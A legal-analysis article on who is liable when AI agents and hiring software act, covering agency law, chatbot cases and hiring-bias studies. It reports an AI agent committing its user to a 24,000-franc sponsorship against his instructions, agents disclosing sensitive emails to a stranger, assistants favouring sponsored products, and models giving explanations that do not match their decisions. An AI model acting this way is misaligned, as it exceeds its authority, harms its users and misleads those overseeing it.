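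The Second Circuit and Judge Lin reach the same result on filters that the client sets, but for different reasons. Judge Lin does not treat a vendor that applies an employer's criteria by rote as the employer's agent, and the Second Circuit holds that such a vendor did not cause the rejection. If the insurer sets its software to reject anyone with less than five years' claims experience, the applicant should sue the insurer. The vendor is a much better defendant when its model determines what makes a good claims analyst and the insurer can't see or change how.

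Many screening products combine the employer's choices with the vendor's. An employer might set the minimum experience, choose from a vendor's list of desirable skills and leave the weighting to the model. A rejected applicant then has to find out which of these led to her rejection. The Second Circuit had a full trial record on that question before it ruled.

| Defendant | Legal route | What the claimant must prove | Outcome |
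|---|---|---|---|
| Eightfold (vendor) | FCRA and California reporting law | It supplied consumer reports without following the required procedures | Motion to dismiss awaiting a decision in July 2026 |
| Sirius XM (employer) | Title VII | Disparate impact or intentional discrimination | Pending in August 2026 |
| iTutorGroup (employer) | ADEA | It rejected applicants because of their age | $365,000 settlement, 2023 |
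| Intuit and HireVue (employer and vendor) | ADA, Title VII and Colorado law | For the captioning claim, refusal of a reasonable accommodation | Agency complaint filed in March 2025 |
| SafeRent (vendor) | Fair Housing Act and Massachusetts law | The score caused an unjustified disparate impact | $2.275 million settlement, 2024 |
| CoreLogic (vendor) | Fair Housing Act | The vendor's practice directly caused the rejection | Vendor won on appeal, February 2026 |

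## Can software be a legal agent, and who is bound by what it says?

Under current American law, software cannot be a legal agent. This does little to protect users from liability, because courts treat a program as its user's tool. A user who lets an AI agent place orders or negotiate will therefore usually have to honour the resulting agreements. Cases are more difficult when the software promised something its user had not wanted or had forbidden.

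### The program as an instrument

Only a "person" can be a legal agent. In law, a person is anyone or anything that can hold rights and owe duties, including companies and governments as well as human beings. Comment e to section 1.04 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency excludes animals, inanimate objects and computer programs, and classes the programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

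DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* compares a program that makes deals to a typewriter or a fax machine. Her view carries some weight because she was the Restatement's chief drafter. If the program malfunctions, even in a way nobody anticipated, its user is in the same position as someone whose fax machine malfunctions. DeMott rejects the comparison with an employee on a frolic, such as a driver who takes his employer's van to the coast. The employer can argue that the driver was pursuing his own ends, but a program's user can't argue this because a program has no ends of its own.

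The comment describes how things stand "at present", and Powell, then a law student at Duke, relies on that qualification in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*. He argues that the drafters had in mind programs that follow fixed instructions, and that courts should recognise systems as persons if they can handle unforeseen situations. If courts won't go that far, he would fall back on the law professor Shawn Bayern's idea of a limited liability company controlled by software, with no human members. The company would be a legal person, so it could be a legal agent.

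A shell company with no staff can be a legal agent because it can own money and a court can order it to pay. A dog cannot be one, even though it acts autonomously, because autonomy has never been what makes something a legal person. A company run by software would meet the same test as the shell company, but if it held only a few hundred dollars, a claimant would gain almost nothing by suing it, and the people who set it up would have a new way to avoid paying. Powell concedes that state legislatures could close this route by amending their company statutes.

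### How the statutes bind the user

Automated contracts are much older than language models, and American legislators addressed them around 2000. The main state law is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (UETA, 1999), a model statute from the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*.

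UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or answer a transaction "without review or action by an individual". Despite the name, this is not a legal agent. As DeMott notes, the official comments call it a machine and the tool of the person who uses it. Under section 14, codified in Minnesota as *Minnesota Statutes Sec. 325L.14* (2025), two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions", and a program can also form one with a human. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* concludes that AI agents can probably commit their users to purchases that nobody has reviewed.

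The federal E-SIGN statute of 2000 (U.S. Code, *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce*) bars courts from refusing to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". TinyFish, a software company, points out that Congress never explained what makes a program's action attributable to someone.

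Under both statutes, a defendant can no longer argue that there is no contract because no human was involved, but neither statute decides who agreed to what. Section 14 of UETA leaves the terms of the contract to ordinary law. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the comments include acts done through the person's electronic agent. This works well enough for routine purchases. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) cites a newspaper columnist whose AI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs. The grocer had no reason to doubt the order, so the columnist probably had to pay for it.

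UETA also protects people who make mistakes when dealing with someone else's program. A customer who types 11 when she means 1 can undo the order if the shop's software gave her no chance to correct the mistake, provided she reports it promptly and hasn't used the goods. No similar rule protects a user from errors by his own software.

UETA anticipated something like today's AI agents. It assumes that programs will act only within preset instructions, but according to one of its comments, software might learn to act autonomously during the statute's lifetime, and courts could then interpret "electronic agent" to reflect that. The comment makes it hard to argue that an AI agent falls outside UETA merely because it runs on a language model.

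### Where the scholars disagree

Most scholars who apply agency law to AI agents don't claim that the software is a legal agent. They use agency law for different purposes, which makes their disagreements look larger than they are.

In a 2024 essay, Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as "risky agents without intentions". Many legal rules depend on what someone intended, and software has no intentions in the human sense, so a company might reduce its liability by replacing staff with software. Ayres and Balkin would prevent this by applying objective standards, such as reasonable care, to the people who design, deploy and use the programs. They use "agent" only as a comparison, since the humans remain responsible, as in DeMott's account. The proposal would change the law mainly where a claimant now has to prove intent, and it doesn't determine how the developer, the deployer and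 the user should divide liability.

Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, combines agency law with the economics of delegation. In his example, a user tells an AI agent to make $1 million on a retail platform from a $100,000 investment. The instruction doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use, when it should ask permission or whether it may pass work to other AI agents. Lawyers and economists have long studied the same problems with human agents. Kolt finds agency law more useful for identifying these problems than for solving them, because he doubts that the usual remedies will carry over. Employers control staff through pay, supervision and the threat of legal action, which may not work well on software that acts at great speed and makes decisions nobody can interpret.

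Desai and Riedl turn agency law into a list of harms for engineers to prevent. They rely heavily on APIs, the interfaces through which one program sends requests to another. For example, a bank's server can refuse a payment above a set limit, however often an AI agent requests it. Desai and Riedl would also train models to follow the duty of loyalty, and have an AI agent explain its plan before acting so that the user can stop it. The argument about APIs is convincing when an AI agent deals with a server, but much weaker when it writes to a person, because no API checks whether an email contains a promise.

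Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls the companies that design, build and market AI agents "shadow principals" because they keep influencing what the software does while it supposedly acts for its user. The term covers vendors as well as model developers. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping assistant whose developer has configured it, through instructions the user never sees, to favour retailers that share revenue with the company. Lee argues that agency law has no category for such a company, so courts have no clear basis for imposing duties on it. She would adapt the duty of loyalty to fill the gap.

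Existing law may cover this problem better than Lee suggests, at least when the company runs the assistant as a service. Although the software cannot be a legal agent, a company that undertakes to shop on a customer's behalf and under her instructions looks rather like one. Taking secret commissions would then be an ordinary breach of its duty of loyalty. Mobley's lawyers similarly argue that Workday, not its software, is the employers' agent. The argument is weakest on the question of control, because a customer who can only type requests has little say over what the company does. A company that merely supplies the model probably hasn't agreed to act for anyone.

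Cheong and colleagues use the same facts to argue against treating AI agents as legal agents at all. They say the software has no single principal, because trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what it does, and that it cannot perform an agent's duties. They cite tests in which most of 23 language models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents, and an experiment in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails containing sensitive personal information because someone other than the owner claimed the request was urgent. In one case the software identified the need to consult its owner but still complied with the stranger's request.

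These are good reasons not to trust an AI agent with one's bank account, but they don't show that it falls outside agency law. A broker who takes bribes is still a legal agent, because the duties follow from the relationship and not from the broker's ability to perform them. The argument that liability cannot deter software is stronger, and it supports the Restatement's approach of holding the user responsible.

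Some of these disputes are about vocabulary. Schneier calls AI agents "agents of the person or organization that deploys them" and DeMott calls them tools, but both would make a company stand by what its chatbot tells customers. The Regulatory Review also summarises a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors to impose legal duties on AI agents directly, without necessarily making them persons. Since the software could not pay for a breach, this would mostly be a requirement for whoever builds it. Lee's proposal goes beyond vocabulary because it would give users and third parties claims against developers that they may not have now. The choice of vocabulary can also matter when a case depends on whether someone exceeded their authority or what they knew.

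### A chatbot's mistakes about prices and people

Air Canada tried to avoid liability for what its chatbot said by treating the chatbot as separate from the airline. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

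Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online small-claims body. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and rejected that argument in 2024. It found that the chatbot was part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on it, and that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part was more reliable than another. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

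In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the tribunal found the airline liable in tort for negligent misrepresentation because it had carelessly given Moffatt false information on which he reasonably relied. He recovered the money he lost by relying on it. People often cite the case as proof that a chatbot's promises are binding, but to win in contract he would have had to show that the chatbot's answer was a term of his ticket. The difference didn't matter much for one fare, but it could matter if a chatbot offered to sell a car for a dollar. The customer would have no claim for misrepresentation without reasonable reliance and a loss, and no contract would form because no reasonable person would take the offer seriously. *Moffatt* also doesn't bind other courts, because it is a small-claims decision.

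The German court that held Google liable for its AI search summaries in June 2026 took a similar view of who is speaking. According to Schneier, Google argued that users could check the results and generally know not to trust AI blindly, but the court rejected both arguments. Under its approach, Google also cannot blame the websites its software drew on, because the software wrote something new.

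An American claimant would first have to get past section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for information that someone else provides. Schneier argues that AI summaries fall outside the usual reasons for this protection because they rewrite their sources instead of passing them on. He calculates that Google might be producing 16,000 faulty summaries a second, based on five trillion searches a year and a 10 percent error rate. Every search would have to produce a summary to reach that figure, so the real number is probably lower, but even a small fraction of it would mean many potential claims. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is already suing Google in an Ontario court over a summary that falsely described him as a sex offender.

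In the best-known American case, Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Walters of embezzling the group's money, but Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. In May 2025 a state trial judge ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

The judge in *Walters v. OpenAI* gave several reasons for rejecting the claim, each sufficient on its own. ChatGPT had displayed warnings that it could make mistakes and could not open the link Riehl gave it, so a reasonable reader in his position would not have taken its accusation against Walters as fact. Riehl soon established that the accusation was false and never published it. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent, let alone that it met the stricter standard of fault for public figures.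 He also admitted that he had suffered no actual loss.

The Georgia judge gave weight to the sort of warning that the German court dismissed, partly because the laws differ and partly because the facts do. Riehl was a journalist who already had reason to doubt the answer, whereas a search engine shows its summaries to anybody who types in a name. A company relying on *Walters* would have a weak defense if the reader had believed the accusation and refused to hire the person it described. OpenAI won because this particular publication did not amount to defamation, and the decision does not suggest that ChatGPT, rather than OpenAI, was responsible for the words.

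### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade?

Contract law sometimes depends on what a party knew. A buyer who realises that the seller has left a zero off the price generally cannot hold the seller to that price. If two programs make the deal without human supervision, no person is aware of the mistake when the contract is made.

Singapore's highest court faced this problem in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, where B2C2 traded using a program that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had largely designed. In April 2017 a failure at Quoine cut the exchange off from outside market prices. B2C2's program was set to ask for 10 bitcoin per unit of ether, another cryptocurrency, when it lacked enough data. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoin. The exchange's software, which was automatically closing out two customers' positions, accepted B2C2's price. B2C2 received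 roughly 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, which were worth about 12 bitcoin at the market price.

Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued for breach of contract. Quoine argued that its customers had traded by mistake and that B2C2 must have known. The court ruled for B2C2 on the contract claim by four to one. The majority held that what mattered was what the programmer knew, from when he wrote the program until the trade. Boonen had chosen the price of 10 bitcoin to protect B2C2, without expecting to profit from someone else's error, so B2C2 had not knowingly taken advantage of anyone. The majority also thought that the customers had been wrong about how the exchange would work, not about the terms of any contract.

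Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on discovering the trades. Anyone who saw a price 250 times the market rate would have known at once that something had gone badly wrong.

The majority's test suits a program whose author chose the price. The judges stressed that B2C2's software was deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produced the same output. With an AI agent built on a language model, nobody picks the price in advance. The model developer knows nothing about the deal, and the user may not be following it. If courts looked only for a person who knew about the mistake, they would rarely find one.

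The instrument view produces an awkward result here. Suppose a shop lists a $4,000 camera for $400. A customer's AI agent records in its log that the price looks like an error, then places the order. If a human assistant had noticed the error, agency law would treat the customer as knowing what the assistant knew, and the shop could cancel the sale. But if the agent is only a tool, its log doesn't count as anyone's knowledge, so the customer could keep a bargain he would have lost if he had used a human assistant. Ayres and Balkin's objective standard would avoid this, and so would Mance's approach, since both depend on what a reasonable person would have realised. Courts in many American states could reach the same result without a new theory, because a seller can often cancel if the buyer merely had reason to know of the mistake.

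### The sponsorship at Davos

In January 2026 Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a tiny San Francisco start-up, asked an AI agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos, then went to bed. The Star's *AI agents* (2026), a syndicated New York Times story, reports that the agent messaged people connected with the event and tried to negotiate a speaking slot, or at least coffee with people he wanted to meet. By morning it had reached a deal with a businessman in Switzerland and, against Heyneman's instructions, agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000).

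Heyneman told the organisers that he could not pay, and they threatened to bar him. He eventually paid almost €4,000 just to attend. The story mentions no lawsuit, and a court might well have applied Swiss law if there had been one, but the facts are a good test of the American rules.

He almost certainly gave no actual authority for the deal. Actual authority usually depends on what the legal agent reasonably believed. Software has no beliefs that a court could examine, so the judge would probably ask how a sensible assistant would have understood the instructions. A request for a speaking slot doesn't obviously include permission to spend $31,000. The wording could change the answer, since "get me on a stage, whatever it takes" would authorize much more than "don't spend anything".

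Apparent authority is harder, because it depends on what the businessman reasonably believed as a result of something Heyneman had done. DeMott discusses two cases with opposite outcomes. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man used an email address at Recovery Express to order old railcars, and his cheque for more than $115,000 bounced. The court held that the company did not have to pay, because an email address shows some connection with a company but not authority to buy on its behalf. Even a night watchman may have one. In *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison* (1917), a record company told its agent to hire singers only on terms that made their pay depend on each recital's revenue. He hired them on the ordinary terms instead, and the company had to honour these because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual restriction.

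Much therefore depends on what the messages looked like. If they appeared to come from Heyneman, the businessman had no reason to think about authority. Contract law generally judges people by their outward words, and he would have seen Heyneman accept. If the messages identified the sender as an AI assistant, the businessman has a weaker case, unless people at Davos commonly let assistants agree to sponsorships. A careful person would probably have asked for confirmation before relying on an overnight promise of 24,000 francs from a stranger's software.

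Heyneman could fare worse under the instrument view than under agency law, because a principal can argue that a legal agent exceeded its authority, and that argument isn't available to someone whose own machine sent the acceptance. A court could avoid that result by asking whether the businessman should have realised that Heyneman had not approved the message, which is close to the question it would ask about apparent authority. DeMott's comparison with a fax machine doesn't help much because a fax machine does not negotiate.

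Even if the deal did not bind Heyneman at first, he could have ratified it the next morning. If he had learned the terms and then given the speech, he would have had to pay for the sponsorship, because a principal cannot accept the benefits of a deal and reject its obligations. Instead he told the organisers that he could not pay. This was probably not ratification, but it was risky because it may seem to admit that he owed the money. "I never agreed to this" would have been safer. Paying the €4,000 did not ratify the sponsorship, because that was a price for attending.

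Mistake is Heyneman's weakest argument. American courts sometimes release a party who was wrong about a basic assumption of the contract, if the other side had reason to know of the error or if enforcement would be unconscionable. But Heyneman was wrong about how his own software would behave, much like the error about the exchange in *Quoine*. The price would have alerted the businessman to the error only if it was far above what sponsors normally pay. A court could also find that Heyneman accepted the risk when he let the software negotiate unsupervised.

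*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) would shift the loss away from users in Heyneman's position. It compares the AI agent to an independent contractor, because Heyneman chose the goal and the software chose the means. It argues that the developer or deployer should be liable if the product could make large financial commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. A user who knowingly gave the software blanket authority to make contracts would share the blame.

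The comparison doesn't settle whether Heyneman owed the 24,000 francs, because the control test is a tort rule and has never determined whether a contract is binding. The labour contractor in the Cervantes case, for example, may have bound its client to a contract without being an employee. Yao's argument works better as a claim by Heyneman against the vendor after he has paid. The founder of the company behind the software, Shortwave, gave that claim some support when he told the newspaper that users might let a bot draft emails but require it to check with them before sending any. Heyneman would want to know whether the product offered that setting and whether it was on by default.

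If the sponsorship did not bind Heyneman, the businessman would bear the loss and have nobody obvious to sue. A human assistant who makes a deal without authority is normally liable to the other side, because anyone who claims to act for a principal implicitly guarantees that he has the authority to do so. The assistant would also be liable to Heyneman for disobeying him. An AI agent can't give such a guarantee or pay damages for breaking it. Courts may therefore be more willing to hold the user to the deal, since he chose the software and could have limited what it could send.

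## Who answers when a multi-step agent runs the hiring?

The 57-year-old applicant's best discrimination claim is against the insurer, which is responsible for the screening methods it uses, whoever designed them. She also has a good claim against the vendor, as the insurer's legal agent. Her claim against the model developer is weak, and she has almost no claim under federal law against the recruiter. No court has ruled on software that runs a whole hiring process, so these answers are inferences from decisions about simpler products and human intermediaries.

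Suppose she found the vacancy herself and applied through the insurer's website, in a part of the country where applicants can bring disparate-impact claims over age.

### From search to rejection

| Step | Who set the criteria | What the insurer delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Search | The recruiter stated preferences, and the software turned them into database queries | Deciding who hears about the job |
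| Outreach | The software worded the messages within the vendor's standing instructions | Describing the job to candidates |
| Ranking | The vendor designed the scoring, and the model applied it to each résumé | Comparing candidates |
| Interview | The vendor supplied the main questions, and the model improvised the rest | Questioning candidates and judging their answers |
| Rejection | The vendor made automatic rejection the default, and the insurer left it on | The final decision |

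People whom a biased search misses rarely find out, so few will sue. Anyone who did sue could argue that the vendor is an employment agency because its software searched for candidates, an argument Mobley could not make. Workday already sells such software. Maatman and colleagues describe Fetch, a HiredScore feature, as suggesting individuals for open jobs. A vendor would reply that it only licenses a search tool and that the employer does the recruiting.

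The outreach could be shown to break the law without statistical evidence. The ADEA bans job notices that indicate a preference based on age, and the EEOC's regulations list "recent college graduate" among the phrases that do so. If the software tells three hundred people that the post would suit a recent graduate, the insurer has probably broken the ban, though it could argue that a personal message is not a "notice or advertisement".

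The applicant lost her chance at the ranking and rejection steps. If the ranking disadvantages older people, the insurer has to show that it rests on a reasonable factor other than age. The vendor is in a worse position than Workday, which says that recruiters made every decision, because nobody at the insurer saw her application. Judge Lin's delegation test fits these facts closely, although she has applied it only to allegations.

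The interview, which she never reached, creates a risk for other candidates. The ADA forbids employers to ask about a disability before making a job offer. Suppose a candidate explains a gap in her career by mentioning cancer treatment, and the software asks whether she has fully recovered. The insurer has probably broken the ban, even though no person wrote the question. In California, the vendor might also be directly liable under *Raines*, the decision on medical screening. *Raines* did not address questions made up by software, but applying it to them would be a small extension.

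The recruiter is unlikely to be personally liable at any step, since most federal appeals courts agree with *Miller* that claimants cannot sue individual supervisors. The insurer is still responsible for what the recruiter typed.

### A method that changes between vacancies

A claimant in a disparate-impact case has to identify a particular employment practice. That is fairly easy with a written test, which stays the same from one vacancy to the next. It may be harder with an AI agent, which might favour recent software training when it fills the analyst's post and unbroken service when it fills the next one.

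The difficulty is partly statistical. Suppose 400 people apply for the analyst's job, half of them aged 40 or over, and only two of the eight people shortlisted are from the older half. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time. If ten similar vacancies had the same result, with 20 older and 60 younger people shortlisted in total, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large less than once in 100,000 times. But the applicant can combine the vacancies only if a single practice connects them.

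An applicant who claims age discrimination cannot rely on Title VII's exception for processes whose parts cannot be separated, because Congress did not add it to the ADEA when it amended Title VII in 1991. In *Smith v. City of Jackson*, the Supreme Court held that the stricter pre-1991 law still governs age claims. The police officers in that case lost partly because they challenged a pay plan as a whole without identifying the practice within it that hurt older officers.

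Two other Supreme Court decisions bear on what counts as a practice. In *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank* (1988), the Court allowed a disparate-impact challenge to a bank that left promotions to its supervisors' judgment. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), it refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over decisions left to local managers, because the women had not shown that the managers used their discretion in a common way. A vendor would compare its software to Walmart's managers. That comparison is weak if one model, under one set of standing instructions, chose the criteria every time, but it would be stronger if the vendor had changed models between vacancies.

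Judge Lin has taken a broad view so far. Chang notes that her order on HiredScore treated the use of Workday's AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" as a "unified policy". That was a preliminary ruling about who should receive notice of the case. The applicant would be wise to take the same approach and challenge the insurer's practice of letting the software choose criteria and reject people based on the results.

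*How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) explains that bias can also come from a combination of harmless parts. Suppose one company's program reads résumés and keeps only the last fifteen years of employment, while another company's ranking model marks people down for long gaps after graduation. A woman who graduated in 1991 would be marked down because she appears to have done nothing until 2011. The paper argues that no single company can see enough to audit such a system, even if they all cooperate. This makes it hard to divide the blame, but under Title VII a claimant may need to show only that the combined process excluded people like her. Under the ADEA, she may have to identify the two parts and explain how they interact.

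Testing a product before sale may miss bias that develops in use. Tech Brew's *AI has a big workplace bias problem* reports on a simulation by researchers at Princeton and the University of Chicago in which models filled 40 positions and developed their own stereotypes.

### How biased are the models?

Experiments on hiring bias in language models give conflicting results, mostly because they test different models on different tasks. The largest, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), tested 14 models on real advertisements for entry-level jobs, using pairs of invented candidates who differed only in having a distinctively Black or white name. Each model judged 24,024 pairs, deciding whether to offer each candidate a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured white candidates by 2.12 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points in a similar experiment on human employers.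 Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, and four, including GPT-5.4-mini from March 2026, showed no significant gap. Most of the newer models also favoured women. Favouring Black or female candidates is still a legal problem, because Title VII protects white applicants and men too.

These gaps are small. Even GPT-3.5-turbo treated the two candidates differently in only 5.8 percent of pairs. But when a vendor screens millions of applications, a two-point gap could lead to many lost interviews.

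Bias can also appear at one step and not at another, so an auditor who checks only one step can miss most of it. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, varying the apparent gender and ethnicity but not the qualifications. Five models, some of them now old, estimated a salary for each candidate, suggested jobs and wrote a short assessment. Every model gave the male versions higher salaries on average, by 0.98 to 2.82 percent, but the job suggestions were only slightly skewed. Much of the salary gap came from the researchers' use of words like "decisive" to describe the men and "empathetic" to describe the women.

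*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found little or no bias by name in four models that assessed 210 résumés. The format of the question mattered more. Numerical scores generally picked up differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail judgments did, and when a model compared two candidates, the order in which it saw them affected its choice. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) reached a similar conclusion. According to a summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), none of the study's 36 planned comparisons between names was significant after correction for the number of tests, and asking for a rating rather than a ranking had effects about as large as the demographic ones.

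A published experiment therefore can't prove the applicant's case or the insurer's defense. Either side would need tests of the model the vendor used, with the vendor's instructions and scoring format. None of these experiments varied the candidates' age, which is a more basic problem for the applicant.

### When the insurer cannot see the method

The insurer's own liability does not depend on whether it understands the software. Sharma and Molamohammadi object that discrimination law assumes employers control hiring from end to end, when they cannot inspect the algorithms they buy. They are right that this makes compliance hard, but it does not give the insurer a defence.

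The insurer's ignorance matters more to the claim against the vendor, because a legal agent must be subject to the principal's control. A vendor could argue that it is an independent contractor because its client cannot direct or monitor its decision rules.

Chang's reply, that the client keeps a right of control, is probably stronger for an AI agent than for a scoring tool. Halfway through the search, the recruiter can tell the software in plain words to include people without degrees, and it will. The Restatement treats the right to give such interim instructions as a mark of agency. The vendor would answer that the recruiter is operating a product, not instructing a company. No court has resolved that point.

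By contrast, a vendor that can replace the model without asking looks less like an agent and more like a business running its own service. A careful insurer might demand the right to inspect test results and veto updates, but those rights would also make the vendor look more like the insurer's legal agent. Vendors that want to avoid liability therefore have a reason to refuse them. Who has control matters mainly if an appeals court insists on the common-law elements of agency, because Judge Lin's test depends on which function the employer delegated.

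### Is the model developer a subagent?

Under the Restatement, the developer would be a subagent if the vendor had appointed it to do part of the work the vendor agreed to do for the insurer. Treating the developer as a subagent makes some sense, because its model reads the résumés and produces the judgments, often on the developer's own servers. The developer therefore contributes far more to the decision than the vendor's telephone company does.

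But a subagent has to agree to act for the principal, and the developer has agreed only to process text. It sells the same service for many unrelated uses and has probably never heard of the insurer. The vendor also has little control over the developer, and their contract usually restricts what the vendor may do with the service. On ordinary facts, the developer is a supplier, and a discrimination claim against it as an agent should fail. The answer could change if the developer trained a special version for recruitment, helped the vendor set the scoring and knew which employers would use it.

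Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the clearest case. The developer may not know that the vendor or the insurer exists. Chang, who otherwise favours a broad reading of "agent", accepts that a publisher of model weights is not the legal agent of an employer that runs the model itself, because the employer has delegated nothing to the publisher. The same reasoning should apply when a vendor runs the model. A company that only rents out the servers is also just a supplier.

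Cheong and colleagues go further and argue that none of the parties fits the role of legal agent because control is split among so many of them. Their argument overlooks the contract between the vendor and the insurer. The vendor agreed to screen the insurer's applicants, and it remained responsible for that work when it rented a model to do it.

Gao and colleagues' figures suggest the choice of model can reverse the direction of the bias. The company with the most influence over that bias may be the one discrimination statutes are least likely to reach.

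### A recruiter who approves everything

Suppose the insurer changes the default so that a recruiter must approve every rejection. The vendor can then say that a person decided, but whether that is true depends on how people treat the software's advice.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 people recruited online. Each participant completed four rounds, with four minutes in each to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable. The first round had no recommendations. In the other three, every participant also saw recommendations that the researchers had written but presented as coming from an AI system. One set treated the races equally, one moderately favoured one race, and one recommended only that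 race.

Without recommendations, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the recommendations were moderately biased, participants' choices matched them closely. When only candidates of one race were recommended for a well-paid job, participants favoured that race about 90 percent of the time. Participants who thought the recommendations were poor still shifted their choices towards them.

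The experiment probably overstates how often a professional would follow bad advice. The participants were not professional recruiters and had nothing at stake. They chose between equally good candidates, so following the software never meant picking a worse one. Wilson and colleagues also discarded 345 of 2,300 rounds because the participant had picked the unsuitable candidate. The experiment shows that a recommendation can settle a close decision, but not that people will reject a much better candidate because software recommends someone else.

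Recruiters in a real workplace behaved differently. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 searches over 27 months at Jobindex, a Danish recruitment company where Kaya works. For each vacancy, the software recommended 100 people from a database, and recruiters could use the list, ignore it or search for others. They ignored the list 37 percent of the time.

Kaya and Bogers divided women's chance of selection by men's, so a ratio of 1 means equal chances. The ratio was 0.70 for the software's top recommendations, 0.81 when recruiters searched by themselves, and 0.85 when they used the recommendations and then searched further. The recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, so the vacancies in each group may have differed. The system hid candidates' names, photographs and gender.

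The two studies probably differ largely because of what people could see. Jobindex's recruiters could find a woman the software had left out, and they had time to look at more than a hundred CVs for an average vacancy. At the insurer, the recruiter originally saw only the eight people on the shortlist. The 57-year-old applicant was not among them, so nobody exercised any judgment about that application, however carefully the recruiter read the other eight.

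How the recruiter used the new approval button would be evidence of who made the decision. A recruiter who opened 60 of the rejected files and reversed five rejections used the software's advice as one input among several, while one who approved 380 rejections in two minutes in effect let the software decide. No court has yet ruled on how often a person must disagree with hiring software before the decision counts as the person's own.

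### The records that would settle it

| Question | Useful record | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Did a person decide? | Which files the recruiter opened, and the time of each approval | Vendor or insurer |
| Who set the criteria? | The recruiter's request, the vendor's instructions and the criteria the software generated | Insurer and vendor |
| Did her age affect her score? | Her application as the software read it, and the exact model version | Vendor and model developer |
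| Did older applicants do worse? | Every applicant's score and outcome, with ages or graduation dates | Insurer |
| Do the scores predict performance? | Studies comparing scores with results at work | Vendor |

The table omits the software's explanations because they are unreliable. Roy and colleagues found that models' decisions often did not match the reasons they gave, and Cheong and colleagues cite research showing that a model can write a plausible rationale that leaves out what influenced its decision. A log entry reading "insufficient recent experience" proves only that the software produced those words. The applicant could still use that explanation as evidence if it is plainly false. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), an age discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that a jury may infer intentional discrimination from an employer's false explanation. That inference is weaker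 when the explanation comes from software, because software has no motive to hide anything.

A better test would be to rerun her application, changing only the dates that reveal her age. The expert would need to use the same model version and instructions, and to repeat the run many times to allow for random variation. If the developer has withdrawn that version, the test may be impossible.

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose a method for organising such evidence. (This is Hannah Chang, not the Chang who wrote about Workday.) They would treat a system's goals, predictions and safeguards as stand-ins for intent, foresight and care, then map how each company's choices contributed to the harm. This could help a court divide responsibility between a vendor and an insurer, but only if the records are available.

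The vendor's bias tests might be the quickest way to answer the question about older applicants, but privilege may keep them secret, as it did in *Mobley*. According to Maatman and colleagues, the court's ruling on privilege rested partly on Workday's statements that the tests were not for business use and that it had not given the data to a regulator. A vendor that uses its tests to improve the product or win customers would have a weaker claim to privilege.

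The insurer needs evidence about the scores to defend itself, but a company that shows privileged material to an outsider usually loses the privilege. The vendor will therefore struggle to keep its tests secret while using them to reassure clients. Privilege also doesn't cover the underlying facts, so the applicant can commission her own analysis if the insurer hands over the applications.

### If the insurer writes the criteria

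If the insurer tells the software to reject anyone without a state adjuster's licence, and the software does exactly that, the vendor should not be liable. Judge Lin's spreadsheet example and the Second Circuit's decision on CrimSAFE both support this, though neither case involved an AI agent.

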